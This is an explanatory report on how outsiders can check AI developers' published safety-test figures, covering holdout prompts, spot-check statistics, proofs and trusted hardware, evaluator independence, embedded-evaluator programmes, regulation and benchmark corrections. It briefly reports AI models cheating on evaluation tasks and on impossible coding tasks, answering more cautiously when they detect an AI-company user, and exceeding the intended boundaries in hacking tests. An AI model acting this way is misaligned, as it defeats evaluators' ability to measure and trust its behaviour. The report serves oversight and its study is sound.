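In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science added advice that testers who adjust prompts or settings should do so on one set of questions and take the final score from another set they haven't looked at, typically 20% to 30% of the total. The network calls breaking this rule one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The same mistake can distort a safety test. If Model M's developer had tuned the model's refusals on the 1,000 prompts it then reported,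 the 1% figure would probably be too low for other prompts.

None of these documents is mainly about harmful-response rates. STREAM's first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, NIST's draft concentrates on capabilities, and the network's guidance leaves out refusal testing and tests of how a model tends to behave. Most of their advice on records still applies to harmful-response rates, but a school district doesn't yet have a recognised standard for judging a developer's 1% rate.

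### Good laboratory practice

Toxicology has had such a standard since 1978, when the US Food and Drug Administration issued rules on *good laboratory practice* after the scandal at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own principles in 1981. Both cover how a laboratory organises and records a safety study, so that an inspector can reconstruct it years later.

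The laboratory names one *study director*, who is responsible for the whole study. The director signs and dates a plan before the work begins, and any later change needs a signed explanation. A quality assurance unit, whose staff take no part in the study, inspects the work and compares the final report with the raw data. The laboratory archives the plan, data and samples. It also keeps a master schedule of all its studies, so a study with an unwelcome result stays on record. Government inspectors visit regularly and audit some finished studies.

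Under the OECD's system for mutual acceptance of data, a member country must accept another member's safety data for its assessments if the laboratory followed good laboratory practice and the OECD's guidelines for that type of test. A pesticide maker therefore doesn't have to repeat a two-year rat study for each member country. Each government can still reach its own conclusion about the pesticide. Governments also review one another's inspection programmes, which gives them some reason to trust data from a laboratory they have never visited.

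Model M's developer could copy most of this. It could name a study director, have staff from another team compare the system card with the logs, and keep a master schedule of tests. If a developer ran a test five times and published only the lowest result, an inspector could then find the other four runs in the schedule. AI results are in some ways easier to check, because a developer can store a model's weights exactly, whereas tissue samples deteriorate. Inspectors could also re-run a test in an afternoon instead of relying on the records.

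Mutual acceptance is harder to copy. The OECD has agreed guidelines for animal tests, down to details such as group sizes and doses. There is no agreed test for harmful responses, so a government that accepted another's result would also be accepting unfamiliar prompts and an unfamiliar judge. Publishing the prompts creates a problem that chemical testing doesn't have, because a developer may train its next model on them. Timing is also a problem, because inspectors have plenty of chances to visit during a two-year study, but a developer may finish its tests a few days before release.

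Good laboratory practice also doesn't make a test sensitive enough to find harm. Academic scientists complained that regulators gave too much weight to industry studies of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, because the studies followed the rules. The scientists thought some of those studies used methods too insensitive to detect the effects in question. A perfectly documented test of Model M with mild prompts would have the same weakness.

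### A spot check of the 1%

Records let an outsider see how the developer got its result. A spot check, which can be fairly small, tests whether new prompts produce a similar result.

Suppose the developer wrote 1,300 prompts, set 300 aside at random, and gave them to a third party before testing Model M on the rest. A checker sends those 300 to the March version, with the same settings and judge. If the true rate is 1%, about three answers should count as harmful. The checker decides beforehand to reject the 1% figure if seven or more answers count as harmful.

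If each prompt independently has probability *p* of drawing a harmful answer, the chance of exactly *k* harmful answers is

P(*k*) = C(300, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(300 − *k*),

where C(300, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* prompts from 300. This gives:

| Harmful answers in 300 | If the true rate is 1% | If the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 0.1% |
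| 2 | 22.4% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 16.9% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 7 or more | 3.3% | 79.7% |

The checker would wrongly reject a true rate of 1% about 3% of the time and catch a true rate of 3% about 80% of the time. Rejecting at six would catch the 3% rate 89% of the time but raise the false alarm rate to about 8%.

The check is much weaker against smaller errors. If the true rate is 2%, twice the published figure, 300 prompts will produce seven or more harmful answers only 39% of the time. A checker who cares about that difference needs a bigger sample. If the checker uses 1,000 fresh prompts and rejects the published figure at 17 or more harmful answers, the false-alarm rate stays below 3% and the chance of catching a true rate of 2% rises to about 78%.

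If Model M's true rate of harmful answers is 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 answers is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The highest rate that would give this result at least 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. A checker who finds no harmful answers has therefore ruled out rates much above 1% but hasn't shown that Model M does better than its developer claimed.

Seven harmful answers also don't show that the developer misreported anything, because its own 10 in 1,000 came partly from luck. If both tests had the same underlying rate, at least seven of the 17 harmful answers would fall in the smaller test about 7% of the time. For eight in the spot check, the chance would be about 4%, which is somewhat harder to attribute to luck.

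Because the spot check uses the same judge, it repeats the judge's mistakes. The checker can look for those mistakes by reading the developer's saved answers. In the earlier example, the judge passed 990 answers as harmless, but eight of them were harmful. Someone who read 300 of the 990, chosen at random, would have about a 94% chance of seeing at least one of the eight.

### What to do after a mismatch

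Suppose the spot check finds 12 harmful answers in 300, or 4%. Before blaming the developer, the checker should look for duller explanations, in this order:

1. *The model.* The checker confirms the version and host, then resends some of the original prompts at the lowest randomness setting and compares the replies with the saved ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that compression or a badly configured conversation format can leave a tester with a degraded model.
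2. *The settings.* A different system prompt, more tries per prompt or a missing filter could explain the gap. Without its filter, Model M had a rate of 3% in the earlier example, which would mean about nine harmful answers in 300.
3. *The judge.* The checker scores both sets of saved answers with one judge. In the earlier example, two judges reported 1% and 4.4% for Model M.
4. *The claim.* If the gap is still there, the checker runs the original 1,000 prompts again. If they now give 4% too, the published number was probably wrong. If they still give 1%, the developer may have tuned the model on them, or the 300 may not have been a random sample after all.

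The first three steps take little effort, and a difference at any of them could explain the gap without changing the 1%. But a checker who adjusts the setup until it reproduces the developer's figure, and then stops, may hide a real error. The network advises testers to compare early results with developers' published scores and to investigate large discrepancies. That is a sensible way to find bugs, but it also brings the two numbers closer together. The checker should record every change and its result, including changes that widened the gap.

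### Proving that a test was run

A developer that refuses to give anyone its weights or prompts could still use cryptography or special hardware to prove that a stated test ran on a stated model.

The cryptographic version is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For Model M, it would work roughly like this:

1. The developer publishes hashes of the weights, the prompts, the judge and the scoring program. It also fixes the settings, including the seed for any random choices, so that it can't keep trying until it gets lucky.
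2. It runs the test and translates the calculations into a very large system of equations.
3. From these it computes a proof that it holds files matching the hashes, and that running the program on them gives ten harmful answers in 1,000.
4. Anyone can check the proof with far less computing than the test took, without seeing a prompt or a weight.

Step 3 takes a lot of computing time. In 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in a little under 15 minutes. At that speed, 1,000 answers would take about 250 hours, and the judge's verdicts could take just as long. Methods have improved since, but leading models are also much larger. Proof systems also usually replace a model's ordinary arithmetic with whole-number approximations, so the model in the proof may not answer exactly like the one customers use.

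Trusted hardware adds much less computing time, often slowing work with large models by less than 10%. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip calculates hashes of the software it has loaded, and that software can record hashes of the weights and prompts. The chip then signs the record with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones.

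The outsider now has to trust the manufacturer and the chip. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract signing keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which a developer testing a model on its own machines would have. Running the test in a data centre that the developer doesn't control would be safer.

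Either method would make it hard to invent a result. It could also expose a switch like the one with Llama 4, if customers could check that the model answering them matched the published hash. But a developer could run five tests and publish the proof for only the best one, unless it had to register each test beforehand. A valid proof also doesn't show that the test was any good, since the prompts could be ones that any model would refuse, or the judge could miss half the harmful responses.

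### Keeping the prompts secret

Publishing all 1,000 prompts would let anyone re-run Model M's test. But later models could then be trained on them, and prompts about weapons or hacking might help someone do harm.

ISED suggests publishing part of a test and leaving the rest with an impartial third party. Comparing a model's results on the two parts can also reveal leaks. If a later model gives harmful answers to 0.2% of the published prompts and 2% of the hidden ones, its developer probably trained it on the published part or something very similar. Developers can generate new training material from a handful of published questions, so according to ISED, testers have to hold back a large proportion to reduce the risk substantially, though how large is still under debate.

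For dangerous material, McCaslin and colleagues recommend publishing at least one question with the sensitive parts blacked out. The developer would give the missing details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which would confirm in the system card that it has seen them. ISED similarly distinguishes between what testers can tell the public, trusted bodies and the developer. Readers have to trust the independent body about the parts they can't see, but that is better than trusting the developer.

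A sample is most useful if the developer doesn't choose it. Suppose 10% of the prompts in Model M's test are harmless questions that don't belong there. If an outsider picks 20 prompts at random for publication, there is an 88% chance that the sample will include at least one of the harmless questions.

If a tester sends hidden prompts to the developer's servers, the developer can log them, so they don't stay hidden for long. To prevent this, the tester can ask the developer to switch off logging, or run the model somewhere neutral. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes a programme that takes the neutral route, in which developers volunteer their models for testing on unseen data in a closed environment. Its first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), so it can't check a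 harmful-response rate yet. Until something similar exists for safety tests, a third party should treat each batch of prompts as used up once it has gone to the developer's servers. Five spot checks of 300 prompts each would therefore need a reserve of 1,500.

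## How independent evaluators and auditors are used

Someone outside the company has to hold Model M's 300 sealed prompts, send them to the model and report the count. Most people who do this work belong to small specialist organisations, many of them nonprofits, such as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SecureBio. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit campaigns for outside checks on AI companies, told NPR there are only a few dozen worldwide. They usually see an unreleased model only at the developer's invitation, so their independence depends a good deal on the terms of that access.

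### Three services that share a name

A system card that says an outsider "evaluated" Model M could mean any of three things.

The outsider may have re-run the developer's test, as ARC Prize did in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra's capability score on ARC-AGI-3.

More often, outside evaluators run new tests instead of repeating the developer's. For its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated too much for METR to give a firm estimate, METR chose the tasks and used its own scoring rules. Such a report can contradict a developer's claim about what a model can do, but it isn't a check on any particular number in the system card.

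The third service is to review the developer's evidence without testing anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarseness of the questions, which testing the model again wouldn't have exposed as problems. It thought the cited answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

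Developers sort the work by purpose instead. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, gives three reasons to bring in outsiders in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025): to confirm safety claims, to add independent methods and to supplement the company's expertise. Work done for any of these reasons could help to "confirm" Model M's 1% figure, so a school district would still need to ask which kind the developer had bought.

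### Who chooses and who pays

If Model M's developer wants an outside test of the model's hacking skills, it normally picks the evaluator itself. An evaluator that writes a harsh report may wonder whether it will get access to the next model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

METR's record gives some idea of how much an evaluator needs developers' cooperation. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, 12 of which METR wrote in partnership with a developer. The other three covered DeepSeek or Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR can also test a closed model after its release without the developer's involvement, but by then the developer has already decided to release it.

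Readers can't judge whether an evaluator is independent if they don't know its name. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared outside testing at eight developers. Google DeepMind and xAI reported using external testers but didn't name them. For Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the institute found no mention of external testers.

Google DeepMind paid its testers for their time. METR accepts no payment for evaluations, but developers give it access and free computing, which it acknowledged in a disclosure quoted by NPR "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also works in a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

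### Access, time and the right to publish

The evaluator next needs enough access to run the test. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and xAI had given some outside testers models without safety training. Google DeepMind's deepest access was to Gemini 2.5 Pro through an API with the safety filters off. Turning off the filters doesn't remove refusals trained into the model, so testers can still encounter them, like Model M's 20 refusals in the hacking test.

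The longest continuous access before release was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five at Google DeepMind and more than five at xAI. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. SecureBio had agreed to five business days with Astra, got four, and cut the scope of its assessment. Even an honest evaluator, if rushed, can miss a skill that three more weeks of work would have revealed.

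The developer may then control what the public reads. In the 2025 comparison, testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release work done under a confidentiality agreement, though they could freely publish tests of the released model. OpenAI also had the final say over what went into its system cards. Google DeepMind's own staff rated the severity of the outputs its testers had collected and wrote the reports, so a homework company reading such a report gets the developer's account of a test someone else ran.

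Developers also want time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include this time. The delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit. But if the model is already on sale, customers keep relying on the old result in the meantime, so the evaluator should agree on a deadline with the developer beforehand.

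### What companies do with the findings

The last step is for the company to respond, which evaluators can rarely require. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center paper that Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies respond anyway.

The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and drew 1,120 separate findings from them. They kept 211 that concerned an identifiable model or developer and reported a problem that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

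For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it to the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 findings (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

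The 86% may overstate the share of warnings that companies ignored, because a company may fix a problem quietly or without crediting the outsider who found it. If companies had done that for half of the 154 findings, they would have responded to 57% of the 179 rather than 14%. But a customer, such as a homework company that reads about a flaw in Model M, usually has no public record of whether the developer fixed it and would have to test for the flaw itself.

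### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders much more access. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies host *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access like that of its own risk staff and may publish what they find. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access".

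Anthropic was the first to act, choosing the consulting firm Accenture for in-house safety evaluation. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, and Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture wouldn't meet.

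On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic can't veto METR's publications and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks the redactions are excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what they contained.

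METR is so far the only evaluator on the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system for outside evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators on the middle tier can publish without approval but have less access than METR. Those on the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A reader who sees "independent evaluator" beside Anthropic's name needs to know the evaluator's tier to judge how much it could see and whether it could publish freely.

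OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has published its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce has published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
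|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information as with a colleague | Approved employees; OpenAI must join the loop for others | OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part |
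| Limits on publishing | Redactions in narrow, agreed categories | Redactions of confidential information; limits on using staff conversations | Redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

Citing Apollo's account, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can use an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

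Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, as saying that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed that they intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027.

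Some of this work could come close to re-running a developer's tests. Transluce will study how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception, and it may run some of its own tests on the same models. METR will do two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which is closer to a research partnership than an audit. None of the announced projects includes a commitment to re-run the tests behind a published system card.

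Employees' willingness to talk to evaluators may matter as much as the written terms. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed one man's claim that colleagues were afraid to speak. Whoever is right, an employee who has read about the dismissals may hesitate to tell an assessor about a test that went badly.

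### What the rules require

Five sets of rules and proposals bear on outside evaluation, and none of them clearly requires anyone to re-run a developer's test.

Appendix 3.5 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers who sign it to have independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and in model testing, proper information security, and an agreement to protect confidential material. The developer must give them adequate access, information, time and resources. For most evaluations, 20 business days is an appropriate minimum. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission.

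The requirement exempts models that are similarly safe to a safe reference model and developers that search early but find no qualified evaluator. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days.

The Code lists test sets and past results among the information evaluators should get where appropriate, and an evaluator could use these to re-run the developer's test. But the evaluator can equally fulfil its role by running new tests of its own instead, so a developer could fully comply with Appendix 3.5 even if no one had replicated its hacking score.

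Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An audit can establish whether a company followed its own safety plan and kept proper records. The auditor could probably do most of that without querying a model, so the audit duty doesn't require anyone to re-run tests.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with AI auditors. AB 1405 proposed a public register where auditors would enrol and people could report their misconduct, but it wouldn't require anyone to repeat a test. SB 813 originally proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, with some legal protection for developers whose models passed. These organisations could require evaluations to be re-run before certifying a model, but the proposal largely left the methods to them. If they competed for developers' business, they would have a reason to keep their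 requirements lenient.

In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR. Because either would satisfy the pledge, a company could hire an auditor who reads its policies and never runs a test.

### Proposed standards for auditors

Evaluators have begun to set their own conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, publishes a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions and lists questions about an evaluation's circumstances and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. SecureBio's lost day with Astra became public through such a disclosure. Transluce has promised to document its work at OpenAI in the same way and to report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined.

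AEF-1 helps a reader see the conditions of a test, but it can't make a developer grant better ones, such as more time for an evaluator that had only four rushed days.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. It proposes four assurance levels, the lowest of which is a time-limited audit of particular systems. Auditors would state the level beside their conclusion, so a clean report at the lowest level would carry an explicit warning that the auditor had taken much of the developer's information on trust.

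The two proposals fit together fairly well. AEF-1 provides a record of the evaluation conditions, and a buyer can use AVERI's levels to judge how much confidence those conditions justify. Neither specifies what the evaluator must measure. Developers have published proposals too, including OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), but a company that faces evaluation shouldn't make the final decision about what counts as a good evaluation.

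### Too few people, and too many secrets

A few dozen organisations could supply enough evaluators to test every leading model from six developers, if each developer released four a year. By the same rough estimate as for the EU's unit, 36 people could test about 27 models a year for each of the Code's four main risks, and these developers would release 24. Critics of mandatory evaluation often say there aren't enough evaluators, but numbers alone don't rule out a requirement of this size.

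The expertise an audit requires is hard to find. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, and Chiodo says an auditor who receives a million files is no better off than one who receives none.

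Evaluators already use AI to cope with the volume of material. The outside team that investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), an article in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The team delegated much of its analysis to AI agents, although it considered them much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, described some of the output from the team's agents as wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Giving evaluators more time would help, even without new evaluators.

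Giving outsiders access also creates security risks. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that models in two outside partners' hacking tests had gone beyond the intended boundaries, partly because of how the tests were set up. Thieves could also steal a model's weights from an outsider who has them. Some of the new pilots use company laptops, on-site work and restrictions on what leaves the building. The security risks justify these measures, but they don't justify letting the company choose the conclusions.

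Evaluators also have secrets, such as hidden prompts, that need protection from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting both sides. Hashes, protected hardware or a neutral test site could protect both sides' secrets in Model M's test, but none of them replaces what an evaluator would learn from talking to the developer's staff.

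### Dependence and false reassurance

Working inside a company can also make evaluators less independent, because they may come to like the people whose work they are judging. Lilian Edwards, a technology law scholar, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's article. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners that bank regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority with legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

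Transluce reported in August that models gave somewhat more cautious answers when they identified the user as an AI company's employee, though the effect was small on average. An evaluator who tests Model M through a company account might therefore measure a slightly lower harmful-response rate than the public gets. Running some of the same prompts through an ordinary customer account would be an easy way to check.

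A more basic objection is that evaluations can give false reassurance. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluation organisations reverse the burden of proof, so that developers may carry on unless somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous. An evaluator with four days to test a system will often find nothing, and the company can then advertise that result as a sign of safety.

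That is a better reason not to treat an evaluation as a licence to release than not to evaluate at all, because the evaluator can put the burden on the company, as METR did in its review of Anthropic's risk report. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that evaluation had produced fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal. It would be odd to give up that reassurance because other reassurance is false.

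### A common pool and an assigned evaluator

Paying evaluators from a common pool and letting a regulator assign them would address their dependence more directly. Anthropic itself says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The 59 random re-runs priced earlier at about $1.2 million would cost each of the accord's six signatories about $200,000. Embedded teams would cost far more, but hiring enough people would probably still be harder than raising the money.

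Who chooses the evaluator matters because some evaluators are more likely to find faults than others. Suppose three qualified evaluators would catch a serious fault in Model M's hacking test with probabilities of 90%, 70% and 40%. The chance of catching it is 40% if the developer chooses the most lenient evaluator, and about 67% if a regulator picks one of the three at random. Random selection also means that no evaluator gains future work by being lenient.

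*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with a similar reform for pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and their factories cut pollution.

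Smoke is easier to measure than harmful behaviour, and Gujarat had many more factories than the world has leading AI developers. The researchers also changed several things at once, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the pool and the random assignment. Some of it may have come from the repeated measurements, which were re-runs. An AI regulator that copied the Gujarat reform would have to pay for re-runs as well.

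## What happens when a relied-upon result is found wrong

Suppose a regulator pays for a thorough check of Model M and finds that the model gives harmful answers 4% of the time, not 1% as reported. By then the 1% figure appears in the system card, the homework company's risk file, the school district's purchasing records and perhaps a Model Report at the AI Office. Somebody has to correct all those copies, and the people who acted on the wrong figure may be owed money.

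### Three corrections from 2026

METR, Epoch AI and OpenAI each corrected or withdrew a widely used measure in 2026. These measures assess capability rather than harmful behaviour, but they also matter for safety. OpenAI, for instance, uses such results when deciding whether and how to release a model.

METR's mistake was in its statistics. To estimate a model's time horizon, it fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on about 230 tasks. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

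P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation also penalised steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

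Suppose a company had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 12 hours, and METR had estimated one model's horizon at 14 hours. The corrected figure could be as low as 11.2 hours, so the company might have taken precautions its own rule didn't require. But the same mistake made METR's 80% horizons too low, so a company that based its rule on those could have taken too few precautions.

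The correction was also smaller than the uncertainty METR had already published, which is often a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, from just under 12 hours to a little over seven. If a 20% change would overturn a decision, that decision probably relied too heavily on the estimate.

In Epoch AI's case, the errors were in the test itself. Its reviewers had once rechecked a random sample of FrontierMath problems and found that about 1 in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the final figure at 42%.

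Scores rose after the correction, which suggests that the old version had often marked right answers wrong. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, puts GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the hardest problems before the correction and 72.5% after it. The corrections probably don't explain quite all of the increase. The first score is equivalent to about 17 of 48 private problems. Epoch then repaired 12 of the hardest problems and removed seven. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 19 of those before and solved all 12 repaired ones afterwards, it would have 29 of the remaining 41, or 71%. Anyone who had judged the model's capability by the old score would have badly underestimated it.

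OpenAI withdrew its support for two coding tests in less than five months. It had published the first, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024, after software engineers had screened the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems, chosen because its o3 model often failed them. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the full set of 500. For example, some problems had tests that rejected any solution that didn't use a function name that wasn't in the task description. OpenAI also found that every leading model it checked could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory.

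OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro, instead. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, objected to the choice and described an outsider's audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The auditor reported this in the test's public code repository and got no reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI did, because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

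OpenAI retracted its recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Leading models were passing 80.3% of all the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes and others rejected good ones, so a model's score could have been too high or too low.

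| Measure | Who found the error | How long it stood | How users could learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | METR doesn't say | Probably about a year | A line in an update log, then a blog post |
| FrontierMath | Epoch, with AI help | Up to 19 months | A warning on the test's page, then a changelog |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 18 months | A blog post |
| SWE-bench Pro | An outsider and OpenAI, separately | Four and a half months after OpenAI recommended it | A forum post, then OpenAI's blog post |

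None of the three organisations mentions writing to people who had used the old numbers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records the correction in one sentence, which doesn't give the size of the correction. Anyone can quote these public measures, so their producers couldn't have contacted everyone, but they could have offered a mailing list for corrections.

The closest case in a system card involves Claude Code Impossible Tasks, a test of how often a model cheats on coding tasks it can't solve honestly. Anthropic published wrong figures for the test, and they went uncorrected for about four months.

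### What a recall would need

If the developer corrects its system card, the homework company's risk file will still contain the old number. The developer would need something like a product recall to reach the people who relied on that number.

The result first needs a version number separate from the model's. The developer could publish the 1% as result 1.0 for the March version of Model M and the corrected 4% as result 2.0, and leave the old figure visible with a warning. Epoch does roughly this with FrontierMath, where the page for the second version links to the first. A buyer who recorded "FrontierMath, 35%" without a version can't tell whether the correction affects that score.

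Each company that uses the result should also keep a list of decisions based on it. Suppose the homework company used result 1.0 to choose Model M and to decide it didn't need its own filter. At 4%, Model M might still be the best model available, but the company would almost certainly want the filter. Without a list, it would have to work out from old emails which choices to reconsider.

Someone then needs to be responsible for passing on the correction. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a correction goes to the AI Office but not to the homework company. The upstream developer could notify its direct customers, but it wouldn't know who had rented the model through a catalogue such as Microsoft's. The catalogue's owner would have to notify those customers, and the homework company would have to notify the school district. Companies could write these duties into their contracts without a new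 law.

Finally, the notice needs a deadline. Suppose 200 companies each receive 20,000 bad requests a month, and their products give harmful answers to 4% of them instead of the expected 1%. Each product then gives 600 more harmful answers a month than expected. Across all 200 companies, that is 120,000 a month, or about 4,000 a day. The EU Code allows six months to replace a lost safe reference model, which would be far too long here.

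It would make sense to set a deadline of a few days for a warning and a later one for the corrected number. Epoch warned its users 32 days before it released the new version, and its early estimate of a third was fairly close to the final 42%. Some early warnings will be false alarms, but a company can respond with little effort, for instance by turning on a filter until the developer finishes checking.

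Sending too many notices would also be a problem, because customers would stop reading them. When Anthropic lowered a web-research score by 0.24 points, a line in the revised system card was enough. Model M's developer could promise to notify customers whenever a corrected rate falls outside the published confidence interval of 0.5% to 1.8%. A correction to 4% would then trigger a notice, while a correction to 1.6%, the true rate in the earlier example of the careless judge, would go in the changelog.

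### Who may have to pay

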